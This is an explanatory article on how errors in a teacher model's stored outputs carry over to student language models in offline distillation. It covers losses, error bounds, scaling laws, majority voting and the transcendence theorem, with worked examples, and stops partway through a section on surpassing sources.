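# How teacher errors pass to student models in offline distillation

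## What is teacher-guided offline learning, and what is a teacher error?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large and expensive to run, and the developer wants a small student that can do most of what the teacher does, but some students are as large as their teachers or larger. In offline distillation, the developer collects the teacher's output, stores it, and trains the student on it without running the teacher again.

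During this training, the student learns only from the teacher's stored answers. Any wrong answers are stored with the right ones and are not marked as wrong. Whether the student learns a mistake depends on how the training works and what kind of mistake it is.

### Tokens, prefixes and trajectories

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model has so far written "The capital of Australia is". This partial answer is called the prefix. The choice of the next token depends on the prefix, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

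A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. For a mathematics problem, it is the chain of reasoning and the final answer. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser), it is the series of actions and the resulting observations. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the toy example of a coding agent that must adapt a program to a new release of a library. The agent reproduces the failure, replaces the outdated function everywhere, finds that the full test suite now fails, undoes the change, writes a small compatibility wrapper instead and passes all the tests. The whole sequence is one trajectory, so a student that trains on it can imitate both the bad patch and the repair.

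### One pipeline from start to finish

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small and fairly typical pipeline. The researchers took 200,000 mathematics prompts from OpenThoughts3, a public collection, and had the teacher answer each one once. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They instructed it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and they set the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable token, to 0.7. The researchers then discarded answers that broke off early or repeated endlessly, and stored the rest with their prompts.

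The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then trained on the stored answers without any further use of the teacher. For each pair of prompt and answer, the student computed the probability of the teacher's token at each position, and the training program adjusted the student's parameters to make those tokens more probable.

The filter in this pipeline removed only broken answers, so a complete, tidy solution with a false result was stored and used as a target. Other pipelines add a verifier, a check that does not rely on the teacher's opinion, such as a reference answer, a unit test or a proof checker. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), open projects such as OpenThoughts and Open-R1 differ in their filters, which include unit tests for code and exact-match checks against known answers. Many kinds of task have no reference answer or test, so these checks cannot be used for them.

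### The two losses

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the stored token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it, and $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities. When the store holds only the teacher's text, the loss is cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

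The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Developers call training on this loss supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. In robotics, the same procedure with actions in place of tokens is called behaviour cloning, and *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for language models too.

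A developer with access to the teacher's internals can store more than the text. At every position the teacher had a whole distribution over possible next tokens, $p_T$, and the student can learn to match it. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, summed over the tokens $v$ of the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

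The loss is zero when the student's distribution matches the teacher's and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to "Canberra" and 0.4 to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". A student that splits its probability evenly between the two has a loss of 0.02. A student that gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 is closer to the truth but has a loss of 0.31.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the identity that connects the two losses: cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution equals the teacher's own entropy plus the KL divergence. Because the teacher is fixed, its entropy is constant, so minimising one loss minimises the other. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, uses the same identity to show that fine-tuning on text the teacher generated also pushes the student towards the teacher's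 distribution. Text provides only one sampled token per position, while stored probabilities also include the alternatives. Lambert also notes that "distillation" in the technical sense once meant only matching distributions, but the term is now used loosely for any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

Storing a probability for each of a hundred thousand or more tokens at every position would take far too much space, so developers keep only the largest few. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) kept the top 100 probabilities per position from an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and used them to train a 3.2-billion-parameter student. The training loss followed almost the same curve as it did with the teacher running live.

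### What the store can hold

In the mathematics pipeline, the store held trajectories written entirely by the teacher, and the student imitated them. This is the most common arrangement, and coding and web agents also learn this way. The training program computes the loss on the teacher's reasoning and actions, and uses the observations, which came from the environment, only as context.

A store of teacher labels holds the teacher's judgements on existing material. A label may be a category or a preference between two answers. The cache that Ryskulov and colleagues built also counts as a store of labels, because its text came from an existing fine-tuning collection and the teacher added only its probabilities, which the literature calls soft labels. The cost gap between human and model labels is widest for preferences. Lambert estimates that one human judgement costs $1 to $10 or more, while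 one from a model costs less than a cent.

A store can also hold teacher scores on student-written trajectories. Here the student writes first, and the teacher then records how probable it finds each token of the student's text. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, collect both once, before training, and compute for each token $a_t$ after the prefix $s_t$

$$A_t = \log p_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

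A positive value means that the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, so training reinforces the token. Training discourages the token when the value is negative. The program reads the teacher's term from the store and recomputes the student's term as the student changes. A teacher error in such a store is a score that is too high for a bad token or too low for a good one, and a reader would not find it by reading the text.

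This arrangement is called offline on-policy distillation. The two terms are compatible because, as Song and Zheng explain, "offline" means the student learns from a fixed collection of text, while "on-policy" means the current student wrote that text. Strictly, the text is on-policy only at the start, because the student changes during training and the stored text does not.

### Why developers work offline

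The most obvious reason to work offline is to save memory and computing time, since a live teacher occupies memory and must process every batch again. In the comparison by Ryskulov and colleagues, removing the live teacher cut peak memory from about 103 to 78 gigabytes and the time per training step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. Wu and colleagues report 30 hours of GPU time with stored scores instead of 120. The store can also be reused. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running the teacher once on expensive hardware and then training many students cheaply. Reuse also means that one bad store can reach many students. Luo and colleagues note that a developer can filter and rebalance stored demonstrations before any student trains on them.

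Developers often have to use offline learning because the strongest commercial models are reachable only through an interface that returns text. They can neither read these models' full distributions nor run the models inside a training loop. Text alone can still improve a student substantially. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama student solved 0.76% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test before training. Training on bare question–answer pairs raised this to 3.43%, and training on the written reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain probably comes from learning the expected form of an answer. On the harder MATH test, the reasoning helped far less, with scores of 12% to 16%, against 11% for bare pairs. Lambert reports that closed providers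 have since stopped returning their models' full reasoning, which has pushed developers towards teachers with open weights.

Pairing a large teacher with a smaller student is "still everywhere", according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, report that DeepSeek V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, were fine-tuned on trajectories from specialist models. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra instead merge their specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the teachers score what the student writes. Some models use both methods. The smaller Qwen3 models were distilled first on teacher output and then on-policy, according to *Beyond Compression* (2026). Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, began its post-training with SFT on synthetic data from open-weight teachers, including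 Kimi K2.5, according to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

That last detail fits a wider trend. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation contributes a shrinking share of a model's final performance as reinforcement learning grows, though SFT sets still reach about a million prompts. So the offline stage is widespread, but for many leading models it comes first, and later training may correct some of its errors.

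### Two kinds of teacher error

A teacher error is an output that is wrong by a standard outside the teacher. Some errors recur and some do not.

A systematic error is a mistake the teacher repeats nearly every time it meets a given kind of input, such as answering "Sydney" whenever anyone asks for the capital of Australia. An unstable error comes and goes when someone asks the same question again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical. They use the word "confabulation" only for such arbitrary errors, not for consistent ones, which can come from misconceptions in the training data.

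Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) test for this distinction in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They check the model's most probable answer to a question against a reference and, if it is wrong, draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 mean the same as the first, the error counts as self-consistent; otherwise it counts as inconsistent. This is a strict criterion, since a mistake that recurs in 14 of the 15 answers counts as inconsistent, and a higher temperature would make more errors count that way. The test also treats each question separately, so it can miss a systematic error that produces different wrong answers to different questions. For example, a teacher that fails to convert minutes into hours in every speed problem gives a different wrong number each time.

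Tan and colleagues used that test to compare nine models, from one billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. If the pattern holds for the teachers of 2026, which are far stronger than these nine, a better teacher makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are systematic. Lambert repeats a similar rule of thumb about preference labels, that human labels are "high-noise, low-bias" and synthetic ones are "low-noise, high-bias".

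If the store holds only one answer per prompt, we can't tell which kind of error it contains. "Sydney" looks the same whether the teacher gives that answer every time or one time in five.

A teacher's reliability also varies by domain. A domain here is a kind of task or subject matter, such as school algebra or drug pharmacology, for which reliability can be measured separately. An average over domains can hide the fact that a teacher is excellent in one and very unreliable in another. Lambert thinks SFT on a stronger model's output is probably most useful when a developer moves into a new domain, and gives research-level physics as an example. The developer is presumably also least able to check the teacher's answers in a new domain.

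### When the teacher is right and the student still fails

A student can also go wrong while its teacher is right. Zhang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen student on the reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter teacher, keeping only trajectories whose final answer was correct. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the teacher scored 69.4% and the trained student 58.0%. Without training, the same student scored 60.2% when given only the teacher's reasoning instructions as a prompt. Wrong final answers in the training data cannot explain the shortfall, because the filter had removed them, though a trajectory with a correct answer can still contain unsound steps.

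They attribute the drop in score to the student having trained on prefixes written by the teacher, when in use it had to continue from its own. As evidence, they reran the training on the same trajectories but gave more weight to tokens that the student already found fairly probable relative to the teacher, and the score rose to 62.6%. Since the data had not changed, at least that part of the drop came from how the student was trained to imitate the teacher.

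The imitation gap is the difference between the trained student's behaviour and the teacher's, and a better teacher can widen it. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, Mistral Small 3.1 produced better students than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. A more capable teacher did help in post-training.

Checking both models' answers to the same question against a reference usually shows whether a student's error came from the teacher or from failed imitation. If the teacher is right and the student is wrong, the imitation failed. If both give the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the teacher, unless the student already made it before training. A larger student or longer training may fix failed imitation, but when the teacher is wrong, closer imitation makes the student more likely to repeat the mistake.

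## Why does a student trained offline reproduce its teacher's errors?

The loss function in offline training pushes a student to agree with its teacher as much on wrong answers as on right ones.

### Where the loss is lowest

Because the teacher's entropy is fixed, training on its text can lower the average cross-entropy only by reducing the KL divergence between teacher and student. That divergence cannot fall below zero. Since $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z = 1$,

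$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)} \;\le\; \sum_v \big(p_\theta(v) - p_T(v)\big) = 0$$

The two sides are equal only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. The loss therefore has its only minimum where the two distributions match, and the formula does not include the correct answer.

Suppose the teacher, when asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2. A student that copies these probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. A student that gives "Canberra" 0.95 has a loss of 2.41, so training moves it towards "Sydney".

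This argument assumes unlimited text and a student that can represent the teacher's distribution. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) bound the error when the text is finite. They treat training on the logarithmic loss as an estimate of the teacher's distribution over whole trajectories. If the student can take any of $|\Pi|$ forms, and one of them matches the teacher exactly, then after $n$ trajectories the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and teacher's distributions is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Squared Hellinger distance is another measure that is zero only for identical distributions.) Doubling the number of trajectories halves the bound. The result holds for any teacher, and they stress that the teacher is "not assumed to be optimal".

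In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) study three small neural networks that represent the truth, the teacher and the student. The truth depends on a hidden factor of adjustable strength that the teacher lacks, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs with a squared-error loss. They prove that the factor's strength affects neither the course of training nor the final distance between student and teacher, so a developer could not tell from the training loss how much the teacher was missing. The student's distance from the truth, however, strictly increases with the factor's strength. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, its remaining error is exactly the teacher's own.

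These are toy networks, and the setup makes the teacher's error systematic. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. It splits the student's error into error passed on from the teacher, error from the student's own fitting, and a bias caused by features the teacher cannot represent. Better tuning of the student reduces only the fitting error. The bias limits the student's performance even when the student could have learned the missing features, because matching the teacher means leaving them out.

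### A bound on the student's success rate

The distance between teacher and student also limits how far their success rates can differ. Let a grader give each trajectory $\tau$ a score $s(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, and let $J_T$ and $J_\theta$ be the average scores of teacher and student on the same prompts. The total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is

$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_\tau |p_\theta(\tau) - p_T(\tau)|$$

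Both distributions sum to 1, so whatever probability the student adds to some trajectories it must take from others, and $d$ is the amount it moves. In the best case, every trajectory that gains probability scores 1 and every trajectory that loses it scores 0, which raises the average score by $d$. The worst case lowers it by $d$. Hence

$$|J_\theta - J_T| = \Big|\sum_\tau \big(p_\theta(\tau) - p_T(\tau)\big)\,s(\tau)\Big| \le d$$

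If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the distance is 0.05, the student is right between 55% and 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the student would have to move at least 0.30 of its probability away from the teacher's choices, which the training loss penalises.

Foster and colleagues remark that a bound of this kind is trivial, and most of their work goes into tighter ones. The bound is also hard to apply to full texts, because two models can give the same correct answers in different words and still be far apart in $d$. A low training loss doesn't guarantee a small $d$ either. Pinsker's inequality gives $d \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so using it to guarantee a $d$ of at most 0.05 requires a KL divergence of 0.005 or less over the entire answer. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) reports a summarisation experiment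 in which the divergence was still about 9 after 50 passes through the data, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything.

The same derivation works if $d$ covers only what the grader checks, such as the final answer. A developer can estimate that distance by sampling answers from both models, but the prompts have to come from the domain in question. If a domain supplies one prompt in ten, the distance within it could be as high as 0.5 even when the overall distance is 0.05.

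### Why this holds for every kind of store

Other losses besides cross-entropy are also lowest when the student matches its teacher. Tiapkin and colleagues note that this is true of any loss that is zero only for identical distributions, provided the training texts cover everything the teacher might write. The choice of loss matters when the student is too limited to match its teacher. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising the usual KL divergence produces a broad student distribution that covers both peaks and much of the space between them, while minimising the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T)$, produces a narrow one on a single peak. Both only approximate the teacher's distribution, and neither loss depends on which peak is correct.

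A student trained on stored text learns the distribution that produced the text, including the effects of the sampling temperature. A student trained on stored probabilities learns the same distribution with less sampling noise. With pseudo-labels, where the teacher labels existing material, the student learns how often the teacher assigns each label.

If the developer keeps only the teacher's top choice, the target is more extreme than the teacher's own prediction. A teacher that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and the alternative 0.45 then supplies "Sydney" every time. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), students with 198 million parameters were overconfident when they learned only the teacher's top token, but their confidence matched their accuracy on real text when they learned from its full distributions.

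Stored scores on student-written text look different, because the student never imitates a teacher's answer. But the average of the token scores $\log p_T - \log p_\theta$ over what the student writes equals minus the reverse KL divergence, which reaches its highest value, zero, when the two models agree. In the Australian example, a student that gives "Canberra" 0.95 gets a score of −1.56 for writing it, since its teacher gives that answer only 0.2. For writing "Sydney" it gets +2.77. Training on these scores discourages the right answer. (With stored text the average is exact only at the start.)

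The same holds when the targets are vectors rather than probabilities. *TALAS* (2026) describes a method for training models that turn sentences into vectors, so that software can compare their meanings. The teacher computes a vector for each training sentence once, and the student learns to match these cached vectors. If the teacher places two unrelated sentences close together, the student is trained to do the same.

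### What can break the dependency

A student can avoid its teacher's errors only if something besides the teacher's output shapes its behaviour, and its own earlier training often does. A student that has already learned that Canberra is Australia's capital may retain this after a short training run on stored teacher outputs that give the answer as Sydney, because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Students that surpass their teachers often rely on such earlier knowledge.

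A developer can also change how the finished student picks its answers. Always picking the most probable answer, instead of sampling, removes an error that is less probable than the right answer but makes a more probable error worse. Suppose the student has copied a teacher that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4 when asked for Australia's capital. The student is right 60% of the time if it samples from those probabilities, and always right if it picks the most probable answer. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the same change takes the student from being right 20% of the time to always being wrong.

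A verifier changes the target the student learns to imitate. On a question the teacher gets right 60% of the time, a perfect verifier discards the other 40% of its answers, so the student learns to imitate a store that contains only correct answers. That store is at a distance of 0.4 from the unfiltered teacher, so the bound still holds and now allows a success rate of 100%. Questions the teacher never gets right are removed from the store, so the student learns nothing about them from the filtered data.

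Clean labels pull the student directly towards the truth. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits the loss equally between matching the teacher and matching real text. The loss is then lowest when the student's probabilities are midway between the two. If the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and the real text always contains it, the student's best value is 0.6. The student's error is then 0.4, half of the teacher's 0.8.

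Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed store, but each stored attempt comes with a reward, ideally from the environment or a test. In imitation learning, as Foster and colleagues define it, the learner sees no reward and can only try to approximate the expert. Suppose a store holds 100 attempts at a programming task, of which 60 pass the tests. Imitation makes all 100 more probable, whereas a reinforcement learning method can favour the 60 that passed and so can end up better than the model that produced the attempts. It is still weak on actions that nobody tried, because the store has no rewards for them. If a teacher model assigned the rewards, the training target again includes the teacher's mistakes.

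### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues measured how a student's quality depends on its teacher's when distillation is used for pretraining. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text the teachers had not been trained on.

The researchers then fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy on held-out text, $L_S$. Its inputs are the student's number of parameters $N_S$, the number of tokens it trains on $D_S$, and the teacher's own cross-entropy $L_T$:

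$$L_S = L_T + g \cdot \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Here $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached if trained directly on the text, and the remaining letters are positive constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$. The formula fits the observed losses to within about 1%.

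The formula's first term is the teacher's own loss, and the second measures how far the student falls short of copying the teacher. As the student's size and data grow without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues built this convergence into the formula before fitting it, so the good fit alone does not prove it. Their separate evidence comes from students larger than their teachers, trained on 8 to 512 billion tokens. Some of these students had a lower loss than the teacher for a while, which the formula cannot reproduce because its second term is always positive. With more tokens, their loss rose back towards the teacher's. Training directly on the text did at least as well as distillation once the student had enough data.

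The formula also describes the capacity gap, in which a better teacher can produce a worse student. Lowering $L_T$ reduces the first term but increases $g$, and beyond some point $g$ rises by more than the first term falls. In the experiments, the divergence between student and teacher grew steadily as teachers improved.

Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each learner builds a function from a list of components and has a limited budget for their total size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. For example, the target might have four components, each of size 1, and the budget might be $\sqrt{2}$. A teacher that can use two components learns both fully and has an error of 1.41. A teacher that can use all four learns each at 0.71 and has an error of only 0.59. A student that can use only the first two components learns both at full size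 from the weaker teacher, for an error of 1.41, but at 0.71 from the stronger one, for an error of 1.47. The student does worse with the stronger teacher because that teacher used part of its budget on components the student cannot learn.

In earlier tests on the GPT-2 and Pythia families, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the size of its student. They also trained 3-billion-parameter students from Llama 2 teachers. The student of the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 22.5 on the reading test DROP, and the student of the 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 18.9. But they made each student by cutting parts out of its teacher, so the larger teacher's student had also lost more of the original network. Busbridge and colleagues treat this size rule as a special case. In their small-scale tests, a teacher of fixed size could also become too good for its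 student by training on more data.

It is less clear how much the capacity gap matters when the teacher's stored outputs are plain text. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the gap may largely disappear in that case, because single tokens carry much less of the teacher's detail than full distributions do. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to carry over to text, but did not test this.

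Busbridge and colleagues' law predicts a student's average loss on web text, which measures how well it guesses the next token across all topics. It does not predict whether the student's answers are correct in a given domain. Two teachers can have the same average loss even if one is far worse at chemistry, and the law would predict the same student loss for both. Results on most of their standard English tests followed the loss, but most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K mathematics and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They warn that a student will inherit its teacher's bias even when its training text is unbiased, but their experiments did not measure this.

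### Why reuse makes an error persistent

An offline store contains the same teacher outputs on every pass. Suppose a teacher generates "Canberra" for a prompt four times in five, but the single stored answer is "Sydney". The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for that token is $p_\theta(\text{Sydney}) - 1$, which stays negative until the probability reaches 1, so every pass pushes the score higher. If the teacher were instead sampled again on each of ten passes, it would generate "Canberra" about eight times. Storing one answer therefore makes an occasional error the student's only target for that prompt, although errors on many similar prompts may still average out. Sampling again doesn't help if the teacher generates "Sydney" every time.

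Tiapkin and colleagues tested the effect of reusing data by treating a three-billion-parameter model as the truth, so that they could measure how far a student was from it. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher on a limited number of this reference model's answers, then trained a 250-million-parameter student to imitate the teacher. With a fixed set of summaries, the student at first moved closer to both models. Later in the 50 passes, it kept moving closer to the teacher on new prompts but moved away from the reference model, an effect they call teacher hacking. The reversal was small, at most a few per cent of the total distance.

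The student's distance from the truth did not grow when the teacher, though just as imperfect, wrote new answers for every pass, so repetition was part of the cause. These students learned from the teacher's full distributions, so their training repeated prefixes rather than single wrong tokens, and the experiment is only indirect evidence for the "Sydney" case. At the same total size, a store with fewer prompts and more answers to each made the problem worse. Storing two or three answers to every prompt, which made the store larger, reduced it. The distance stayed stable with only one to three passes, so a short run avoids this harm, but it still teaches the student any mistake that the teacher repeats from prompt to prompt.

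## Which teacher errors average out, and which are copied?

Whether a student copies an error depends mainly on how often the teacher makes it compared with how often it gives the right answer. With two possible answers, as in the example of Australia's capital, a student that picks its most probable answer will give the one the teacher gave more often. With more than two, the result also depends on how the teacher's errors are spread among the wrong answers.

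### A worked example

Suppose a teacher faces two kinds of question. On kind A, it gives the right answer in 60% of samples and each of four wrong answers in 10%. On kind B, it gives the right answer in 30% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 70%.

A student that matches this teacher and samples from its own probabilities is right 60% of the time on A and 30% on B, just like the teacher. If it always gives its most probable answer instead, it scores 100% on A and 0% on B.

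Other temperatures give results in between. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Lowering the temperature makes the right answer more likely on questions of kind A and less likely on kind B. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is $0.36/(0.36 + 4 \times 0.01) = 0.9$ on A and $0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) \approx 0.16$ on B.

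Collecting more answers from the teacher has a similar effect. Suppose the student memorises the stored answers to each question and gives the most frequent one, breaking ties at random. It is then right this often:

| Stored answers per question | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 25 | over 99% | 2% |

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general rule for majority votes. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability. The chance that the right answer gets more votes than a particular wrong one therefore approaches 1 if the right answer is more probable and 0 if it is less probable, so more data of the same sort cannot correct kind B.

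A teacher that is right only 20% of the time can still have the right answer as its most probable one, for example if eight wrong answers share the remaining 80% equally. A student can also copy a wrong answer that the teacher doesn't give every time. Tan and colleagues' test counts an error as self-consistent only if 15 further samples all repeat it, so it would almost never flag errors of kind B. If the teacher gives the wrong answer 70% of the time at the test's temperature, the chance of 15 repeats in a row is about 0.5%, yet a student that picks its most probable answer makes this error every time.

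*ErrOPD* (2026) shows the same pattern in language models. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to break off a list of product codes after the seventh item. One teacher did so in 48% of samples and another in 78%. After 42 training steps with the usual KL divergence, their students made the error in 25% and 63% of samples, respectively. When the students instead picked the most probable token every time, a program could parse 94–96% of the lists from the 48% teacher's student, but only 16–21% of those from the 78% teacher's student. Parsing can also fail for reasons other than this error. The experiment is only a partial match for offline distillation because the students trained on text they had written themselves.

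### The transcendence theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when a student can beat everyone who produced its training data. They assume $k$ experts, each with its own probabilities $f_i(y \mid x)$ for answering input $x$ with output $y$. A randomly chosen expert answers each training input, the data are unlimited, and the student can represent any distribution. Training on cross-entropy then gives the student the average of the experts' distributions:

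$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Each output gets a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the student samples from $\bar f$ at a temperature of 1, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

A student trained on the outputs of several experts can outperform all of them when it is sampled at a low temperature. "Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" calls outperforming every expert transcendence, and proves that it happens at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, the student's most probable outputs earn a higher average reward than the best expert does.

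The simplest case has one noisy expert. With probability $\rho$ it picks an output at random from the set of possible outputs $Y$, and otherwise it answers as a perfect expert $f^*$ would:

$$f_\rho(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho}{|Y|} + (1-\rho)\, f^*(y \mid x)$$

Kind A fits this model, with five possible answers and $\rho = 0.5$. The right answer gets $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ and each wrong one gets 0.1. The right answer stays ahead for any $\rho$ below 1, so even an expert that guesses 99% of the time could produce a perfect student, given enough data. Kind B doesn't fit for any value of $\rho$, because its errors aren't spread evenly as random guesses would be. The theorem also covers several experts who are each perfect on one part of the inputs and guess elsewhere. When they all answer the same question, the guesses are spread evenly across the possible answers, so the expert who knows that part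 makes the right answer the most likely.

When the teacher is a single language model, the developer could get the same improvement by lowering the teacher's temperature, so the student outperforms only the teacher's sampled answers. Long answers complicate this, because picking the most probable token at each position does not always produce the most common final answer. For example, the teacher may reach the right answer through many differently worded solutions, each improbable on its own, but reach a wrong answer through one standard wording.

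### Chess players as teachers

To test the theorem, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used human chess players as the experts. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and made three training sets, limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained models of 50 million parameters on each set to predict the text of a game, character by character. They gave the models no board or rules. The models then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which they failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

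At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This would happen if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

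They attribute the 1500 model's result to too little variety in its players' errors. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000 players. As evidence, they show that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This evidence is fairly thin because it comes from three data sets and leaves out most middle-game positions, which almost never recur. Moves could also vary less because better players agree more often on good moves.

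### When sources share their errors

Adding more teachers helps only as far as they make different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. Each model is right with probability $\alpha$, and a hidden, normally distributed variable decides whether it errs. The hidden variables of any two models have correlation $r$. With infinitely many models, a majority vote is still wrong with probability

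$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 70% of the time, the vote errs on about 15% of questions at a correlation of 0.25, on 23% at 0.5, and on 30% at 1, where extra models add nothing.

Real models seem to share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some agreement on wrong options would arise by chance, since each question has only a few, and the vote weighted all models equally, regardless of their accuracy. Even so, a student trained on the pooled answers of these 15 models would probably learn many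 of their shared misconceptions.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to sources that differ in their topics as well as their errors. They distinguish three ways a student can surpass its sources, and test each with simulated experts who write paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places.

*Skill denoising* is the averaging described above. For each fact, an expert had a fixed probability of holding the correct version and otherwise held a random substitute, such as the wrong country. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the resulting text. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it picked its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed near 20% at a temperature of 1.

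*Skill selection* can work even when most sources share a misconception, if the sources who know a subject write about it more. Suppose 30% of writers know the right answer to a question of kind B and 70% believe the same wrong answer. If those who know the right answer write about the question three times as often, it makes up $0.9/(0.9+0.7) = 56\%$ of the text and becomes the most probable answer. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a student sampling at a temperature of 1 can surpass both only if, on average, the better expert on an input is also the one more likely to write about it. In their experiment, each expert had 1% or 10% of the facts right, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects.

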